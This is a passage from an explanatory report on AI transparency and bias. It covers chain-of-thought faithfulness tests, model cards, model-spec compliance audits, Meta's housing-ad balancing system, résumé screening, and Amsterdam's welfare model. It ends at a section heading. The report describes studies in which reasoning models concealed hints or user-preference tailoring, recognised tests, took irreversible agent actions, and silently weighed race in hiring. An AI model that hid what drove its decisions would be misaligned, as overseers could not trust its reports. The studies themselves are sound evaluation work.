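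The calculation may still be unfair. A table could deduct points for living in certain postcodes, and if most people there belong to one ethnic group, the model would openly discriminate against them. Less obviously, deducting 30 points for a short credit history will tend to hurt young people and recent immigrants, however reliably they pay their bills. The table doesn't show how many people in each group lose those points, because that depends on who applies. The lender therefore still needs a bias audit. If the audit finds a gap, a readable model makes it easier to see which rule to change.

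### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many newer ones, called reasoning models, write out a chain of thought before they answer. An employer that used one to screen résumés could store this text as a record of why it rejected candidates. But a model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answers, and the reasoning can leave out something that affected the result.

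In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

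Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. For example, one said that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The five hints made of added text changed the model's answer about a third of the time. When the answer changed, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

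These figures don't show that models have become more open since Anthropic's test. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition greatly affects the rate. When the hint was a professor's opinion, an automated judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint put the rate at 54%, while a second procedure that counted certain key phrases as acknowledgment put it at 97%. Models evidently often mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer.

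Models acknowledged the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but they were told to select exactly one option, so some may just have kept their answers brief. Either way, a rejected candidate who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

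Workplace assistants also take in information from emails and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of which side the user preferred, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently retrieved.

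All 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to suit the user when evidence of the user's preference came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording that decision. For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers. In every model, this share was 3 to 21 points higher when the evidence came through the tool. If a hiring assistant inferred from a manager's emails that the manager preferred younger candidates, its log might therefore be unreliable for detecting age discrimination.

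Telling models to attribute each piece of information to its source didn't reliably fix this. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for evidence in the user's message. Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna, another OpenAI model, read the transcripts and rate how far each answer had been tailored. Given one tailored and one untailored transcript, it rated the tailored one higher a little over 70% of the time. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised that rate by less than two percentage points.

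### Model cards and transparency scores

Developers usually document a model in a model card, a short description of its purpose, training data, test results and limitations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models, had a card, and that the median card was only about 238 words long. Popular models are more likely to have one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models.

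Many model cards are missing a lot of information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to convert 97,940 Hugging Face records into standard inventories, and the fields for model-card documentation were on average 19.5% complete. The true figure could be higher because the software may have missed some information written in ordinary prose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assessed 100 cards and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability. A bank that downloads a model will probably learn from the card how the model is built, but not how to explain its decisions to customers.

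*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 model cards by hand and found only a weak correlation between how complete they were and how well the models performed. Cards may still influence which models people choose. When *What's documented in AI?* (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, downloads tended to increase.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of disclosure by large AI companies, which it scores on 100 indicators. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how far its training data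 overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap can inflate a model's test results, since its training data may have included the answers.

The average was 58 in 2024, but part of the fall since then may come from a change in the measure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

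The index measures what companies disclose, and companies that prepared their own reports for it scored considerably higher. A high score is useful to outsiders who want to check a company's claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are true.

### Published rules and actual answers

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents are easier to test than most model cards because testers can check each rule against the model's responses to prompts.

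*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) generated 20 prompts for each rule and used each developer's own model to judge the answers. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. *SpecEval* deliberately chose prompts that would produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models comply in everyday use. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Google, whose rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot described in 2022.

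The judging created problems too. Under one OpenAI rule, models should respond to emergencies with disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would help to prevent the harm the rule was about. Those answers were arguably better than the ones the rule called for.

OpenAI has since published its own results in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts covering all the text-related parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the gain over GPT-4o was to be expected, since OpenAI had changed the rules after training GPT-4o. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the prompts by importance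 or by how often such requests occur.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used a tougher test, in which an AI auditor pressed the model over several turns of conversation. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and violations of OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The remaining failures included invented figures, irreversible actions by AI agents, and trouble with personas when users asked whether they were talking to an AI.

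OpenAI reported 13% non-compliance on simple requests, while outside testers found 3.6% under pressure. The models differed slightly, but the standards differed more. OpenAI's grader scored answers from 1 to 7 and counted even a 5 as non-compliant, whereas the outside testers counted only violations that they had confirmed in a second review. The large improvement since GPT-4o, which appeared in both tests, is better supported than any single compliance rate. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so documented test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision to the company's auditing tool that was partly meant to counter this.

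Sometimes the rules in a document conflict, so no model could fully comply with them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models to trade off principles such as helpfulness and safety, and found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the rules. When an auditor finds a violation in such a case, the fault may be in the document.

### How an accurate document becomes false

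A document that was correct at release can become false when the developer changes the model. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more inclined to flatter and agree with users, contrary to OpenAI's published rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that OpenAI updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules. Outsiders don't know which version of the rules the company used to train a particular model.

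A change in users can have the same effect. Suppose a credit model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 15% of self-employed ones. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the overall error rate is 6%, and the lender records this in the model's documentation. The lender then advertises to freelancers until half of its applicants are self-employed. The error rate rises to 10%, although the model has not changed.

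Paul and Nandy documented the effect of changing data in a real advisory chatbot, which drew its answers from 84,000 documents. Staff rebuilt this collection three times over six weeks, and the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. If the chatbot's 12,000 daily queries resembled the test questions, it gave about 470 more faulty answers a day. The company never updated the fact sheet that described the system. Staff also edited the chatbot's instructions three times in eight weeks without a compliance review.

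Paul and Nandy propose automated checks that compare the current document collection with the version in use at the last assessment, and require a new assessment if the two differ. Such a check caught the first rebuild. Together with other checks, it detected all eight problems that a manual audit of the chatbot had found, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. However, the designers of the checks tested them on only two systems, and software of this kind can detect only the problems that someone thought to include.

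## Controlled tests of bias mitigation in advertising and résumé screening

When an organisation tries to correct a fault in its system, the correction may not work. Researchers have tested corrections to Meta's delivery of housing ads and to language models that screen résumés by running each system with and without the correction.

### How Meta's system adjusts an ad's audience

A landlord who pays for an ad on Facebook chooses whom to target, but Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see it. The algorithms favour people who seem likely to respond, which can produce a mostly white or mostly male audience even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that this way of delivering ads and some of its targeting tools broke the Fair Housing Act, and Meta settled immediately. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*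 (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054 and develop the Variance Reduction System.

The system compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the landlord's targeting choices and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw this ad. The comparison counts impressions (single displays of an ad to one person), so someone who saw 600 ads in those 30 days counts three times as much towards the eligible audience as someone who saw 200.

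For each group g, the eligible ratio E is the group's share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received from any advertiser. The delivery ratio D is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The "variance", which is not the variance of statistics textbooks, is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |E(g) − D(g)|

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the ad's impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Meta calculates the variance separately for sex, which it takes from people's profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surnames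 and ZIP codes.

The system reduces the variance by changing the advertiser's bids. Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads that target that person. Each ad's value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking, plus a score for the ad's quality. If the landlord's ad has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05, its value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, and it loses to an ad with a value of 0.30. If too few of the ad's impressions have gone to men, the system might raise the bid by half when showing the ad to a viewer is likely to reduce the variance. The ad's value is then 15 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.35, and it wins.

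The part of the system that makes these adjustments uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the variance. It does not receive anyone's sex or race. Advertisers can't see the adjustments or what they cost.

### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023 Meta agreed with the Justice Department on targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance is within a given limit. The targets allow some ads to exceed the limit. The table gives the targets and the coverage Meta achieved from May to August 2024, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

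| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and paid the independent reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This rules out mistakes in the final calculation but not in the totals, to which Meta had added noise for privacy. Guidehouse checked earlier steps on invented data. It found that coverage was sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone an estimated race, though it considered Meta's 50%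 threshold reasonable.

Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer ran no test ads and received no information on costs. The coverage figures also don't show how many ads would have met the limits without the system, so they can't be used to measure the system's effect.

### Thirty-six pairs of ads

To measure the change, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Advertisers have to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for six other things: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. Meta's usual algorithms were likely to show most of these to a skewed audience.

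The researchers drew audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so for the race comparisons they took Black people from some media regions and white people from others, so that a viewer's region indicated their race. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received at least 1,100 impressions. Testing six ads on three audiences for two characteristics produced 36 pairs.

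Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender pairs are less informative because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 (83%) without the system. That is close to the 84.5% that Meta's target requires for larger housing ads. The test ads weren't a representative sample of housing ads, but the similarity suggests that the gender targets may have been easy to meet.

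Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with the system. The race result therefore partly compares those ads with themselves, which would hide any skew they all shared. However, an independent check makes a large shared skew unlikely. About 43% of the people on the lists whom Meta matched to accounts were Black, and Black users received 42% of impressions on average for the ads that ran with the system.

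Balancing the audience reduced an ad's reach, meaning the number of different people who saw it, by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. Most of the cost increase follows from the lower reach, because both ads in a pair had the same $20 budget, and reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 10.9%. A landlord would have to spend more or accept a smaller audience.

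Imana and colleagues found that, with the system on, the hair-product ad often didn't reach more of the people who had previously missed out. Such a gain might have justified the smaller total. In all three gender pairs and one of the three race pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. In another race pair, one group lost substantially and the other had no corresponding gain. This is called levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

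Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the system. Variance stayed above 10% for both job and credit declarations. The test used only one ad, unrelated to jobs or credit, but the result was similar for all three audiences. This is enough evidence not to assume that the voluntary version works as well as the one the settlement requires.

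The job and credit results suggest that the bid adjustments changed the audience in the main test, rather than the targeting restrictions that come with declaring a housing ad. According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, job and financial ads have the same restrictions, but declaring those ads did much less to balance the audience in the test.

The test also had more serious limits. The two ads in a pair went to different people, to stop them competing with each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. This is unlikely to explain a drop in racial variance that occurred all 18 times, but it makes the figures for reach and cost less certain. The ads were all small and ran in one state, and the race comparisons covered only Black and white users. The test also doesn't show how skewed real housing ads would be without the system, since an ad for a product aimed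 at Black women may well be more skewed than an ad for a two-bedroom flat.

### How Meta could meet the targets with little benefit

Meta could also meet its targets without helping many people, because the targets count impressions, including repeat views by the same person. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, although 100 times as many men saw the ad. Imana and colleagues use this example to criticise the terms and don't claim that Meta delivers ads this way. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that any such system should instead be judged by how many different people see an ad.

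The terms also permit levelling down. Suppose an ad should be shown equally to women and men, but women receive 600 impressions and men 400. Meta could cut the women's impressions to 400, which would reduce the variance from 0.1 to zero without showing the ad to any more men. Imana and colleagues recommend a rule that total impressions must not decrease. Levelling down did occur with their hair-product ads, but that doesn't establish how common it is among housing ads.

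The largest potential loophole is that an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much towards coverage as an ad with a million. If 81% of ads must meet the 10% limit for race, the other 19% may exceed it, and the targets allow those to be the ads with the most impressions. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Under the stricter 5% limit, 39% of ads are exempt, and they could account for 90.3% of impressions.

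No evidence shows that Meta has exempted its largest ads. The estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, and the Justice Department said in 2023 that the system would operate on all housing ads. In mid-2024, only 14.5% of ads with over 1,000 impressions exceeded the 10% limit for race. But the published coverage doesn't show whether those ads were large or small, and the researchers' own $20 ads couldn't show how Meta treats a $20,000 ad. Guidehouse could find out by comparing the impressions of ads that met the limit with those of ads that didn't, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

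The targets also leave out religion, disability, family status and national origin, which the Fair Housing Act covers. The system measures only sex and estimated race, and it measures them separately, so it can miss disparities affecting combinations of the two. If an audience had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and half of an ad's impressions went to Black men and half to white women, both variances would be zero even though no Black woman had seen the ad.

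### A simpler way to balance an audience

Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with the much simpler method of splitting the budget. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They repeated this comparison for a total of 36 pairs. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

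This shows that Meta's system is more expensive than it needs to be. Because the comparison was with Meta's system, not ordinary delivery, it doesn't show that balancing an audience is free. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups may cost more to reach than others. Most advertisers couldn't use the method themselves, because they don't know the race of the people they target and Meta doesn't let them choose the sex of the audience for a housing ad. Meta could apply it for them using its existing estimates of race. Imana and colleagues present the method as a reason to look for better designs, not as a finished solution.

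When Meta (2023) announced the system, it said the goal was to help ensure that the people who see an ad more closely reflect its eligible audience. The test suggests that the system met this goal for housing ads. The goal doesn't cover how many people see an ad or what it costs to reach them.

Court oversight of the system was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs it. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Meta's instructions for advertisers, updated in May 2026, still require them to declare housing, job and financial ads and still restrict the targeting of those ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' policies, recorded that Meta's page on these categories was still in place in September. But the declaration and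 targeting rules date from an earlier settlement in 2019, so Meta could keep them and still switch off the bid adjustments.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that screens résumés with a language model can add a sentence to the model's instructions telling it to ignore race and sex. Earlier studies found that this nearly eliminated bias, but their prompts contained little more than a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instructions still work when the prompt resembles one an employer might write.

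Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, so that the same applicant appeared to be Black or white, male or female. The model then decided whether to offer an interview. Any difference in interview rates between the versions must come from the names. The researchers tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results.

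With simple prompts, the gap between Black and white applicants was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models tested. The next prompts added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, despite the same anti-bias instructions. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

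The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white applicants, and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that passages about diversity in Meta's description of itself caused this, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted those passages. The cause is still unclear, but the model was making decisions on the basis of race after being instructed not to.

Such a gap may or may not count as adverse impact, depending on what share of applicants the model accepts. Interview rates of 50% and 61% give an impact ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Rates of 20% and 31% also differ by 11 points but give a ratio of 0.65, which fails. An employer that interviews a small share of applicants would therefore be more likely to fail the rule with the same model.

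Changing the prompt had unpredictable effects. The gaps in the commercial models disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked for reasoning before each decision, then returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could test its prompt, find no bias, and later introduce some by mentioning that the job is competitive. To catch this, the employer would have to retest the exact prompt in use after every edit.

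Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Where the commercial models showed a significant gap, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no case in which the reasoning mentioned race or sex. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and again found no mention of either. Models often left out what had influenced them in the tests with planted hints, but in these résumé tests they never mentioned it, perhaps because a résumé nearly always contains a respectable reason for either decision.

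### Changing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and sex at all. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Characteristics such as race often correspond to a particular direction among these numbers, so the average activation for text about white applicants lies further along that direction than the average for text about Black applicants. The researchers found the directions for race and sex from a separate set of invented scenarios. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

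v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Suppose text about white applicants averages 6 along the race direction and text about Black applicants averages 2, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5 moves down by 1 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end at 4. The rest of the activation stays the same. The model can no longer use this direction to tell applicants apart by race, but it still has information about their work experience.

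This change worked much better than the instructions. Across the four open-weight models and all realistic prompts, the remaining gap was typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The change also worked when the résumé gave no name but listed an alumni group. Without it, models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory, a bias that removing names from résumés would not have prevented.

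Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models were already unbiased, their average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. These results are reassuring, but they don't show whether the altered models still choose the best-qualified candidates.

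The result may not hold everywhere. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan tried a related method on two smaller models in 2025, but it removed only about half the bias and transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and white, male and female applicants, and their prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions. They also cite a large study that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points, so realistic details don't always produce a large bias. No recruiter saw the outputs, so measuring any effect on hiring would require records of real decisions.

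The method also requires access to the model's activations. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has this access, but one that sends résumés to a commercial model usually controls only the prompt. That employer would have to rely on the developer to apply the method, or on prompt instructions like those that failed in the realistic tests.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models might behave differently. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, but on a different kind of system. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates, then made versions with added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Their software ranked the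 candidates by how closely each résumé matched a job description, and they compared the rankings on nine measures.

Most results were within the limits the researchers had set, including the changes in candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist. Results were borderline on two measures, how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking put qualified candidates first. One of the borderline results came from the résumés with no demographic signal added, so bias against a group can't explain it. An employer that treated every borderline result as discrimination could correct a bias that wasn't there. The study does not replicate Karvonen and Marks' experiment, since it didn't test race or any correction, and its software compared texts instead of asking a model for a decision.

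## Before-and-after evidence from welfare screening and health care

An organisation that corrects a system already in use usually has to compare the results with earlier ones, unlike the researchers who tested Meta's ads and résumé screening. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for screening welfare applications is unusually well documented because the city disclosed the model and let journalists test it. Two corrections in US health care took different approaches, and one has a record of what happened to patients afterwards.

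### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first check. It hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right about a larger share of them.

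The city adopted most of the controls that experts recommend. It chose a type of model that people can read, with 15 features such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Staff assessed the model's likely effects on privacy and human rights. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

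In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the project, arguing that the model infringed people's rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued.

The training data were a weakness from the start. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, it could reproduce that bias. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists' account of their tests, more than half of the training cases had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

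### Four ways to measure the same errors

Lighthouse Reports published the results of the city's first model for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A flag counts as wrong if a person who checks the application concludes it did not need investigating.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
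| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that missed the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The choice was reasonable, but it made the bias look smaller. The false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but among people whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged.

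The two results differ because fewer non-Dutch applications were in order, at least according to the people who checked them. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those who did not need investigating, so 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% of Dutch applicants did not need investigating and 47% did. The same calculation shows that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. Both shares, called base rates, are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the table is useful for comparing the measures but not for estimating how often the model would be wrong in everyday use.

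### Why the measures cannot all be equal

When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise all the usual error measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces one version of this result, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra, to a 2017 paper by Chouldechova.

Let b be a group's base rate, f its false positive rate, d its false discovery rate, and t the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model catches. As shares of the whole group, the wrong flags are then f(1 − b) and the correct flags are t·b. Since d is the share of flags that are wrong, the ratio of wrong to correct flags is d/(1 − d). Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

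f = t × d/(1 − d) × b/(1 − b)

Suppose the model caught half of the applications that warranted investigation in both groups, and 40% of its flags were wrong in both. With the base rates above, the false positive rate would be about 30% for Dutch applicants and 49% for non-Dutch applicants. To equalise the false positive rates, the city would have to accept a difference between the groups in the share of cases caught or the share of flags that were wrong. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that all three rates can match only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for models that give people a score instead of a yes or no.

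However, some of the measures can be equalised together. The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so a model that equalised those two would equalise it too. The model would still have a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants and miss a larger share of their applications that needed investigating.

The result rules out equality on every measure but allows every gap to shrink, so it doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose better data helped the city avoid half of the wrong flags in each group without missing any more of the applications that needed investigating. The gap in the false positive rate would fall from 18.0 to 9.0 percentage points, in the false discovery rate from 6.3 to 4.7, in the share flagged from 18.5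 to 16.5, and in the false positive share from 4.0 to 2.0. The gap in missed cases would stay the same.

A conflict is more likely when an organisation has no better information and only changes whom it flags, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. It then has to decide which errors matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false positive rates matter for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It also suggests that a screening test that only prompts a second look may call for equal rates of missed cases. A welfare flag falls somewhere between these cases because the second look it prompts can involve a home visit.

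Philosophers and statisticians also disagree about whether unequal false positive rates are unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using them as a measure of fairness. This view has some mathematical support, since a difference in base rates is enough to make false positive rates unequal. But Amsterdam's base rates came from officials' judgments. If officials were too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference in base rates came from bias, and no measure that uses those judgments would reveal it.

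### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested Smart Check on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Officials rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the model would not simply have automated the existing bias.

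To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. A model learns by reducing its total error over past cases, and a weight determines how much each case counts towards that total. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 40 and 60 respectively were investigation-worthy. A common form of reweighting makes the data count as if each group had 50 investigation-worthy applicants. Each investigation-worthy non-Western case gets a weight of 50/60 = 0.83, and each of the other 40 non-Western cases gets 50/40 = 1.25. The Western cases get the reverse. Relying on features that distinguish the two groups then reduces the model's error less, even though the model is never given anyone's nationality.

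Amsterdam changed the weights in these directions, and the correction worked in testing. The false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city's internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The correction also substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the reweighting made this disparity worse. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a related problem, that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

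Similar side effects can occur outside Amsterdam. In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the predicted condition is more common. It also notes that reweighting may correct harm when the labels undercount a group's true cases, as can happen when doctors screen some patients less often. Whether reweighting is a good idea therefore depends on how wrong the labels are, which can't be determined from the reweighted data.

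### What happened in the live pilot

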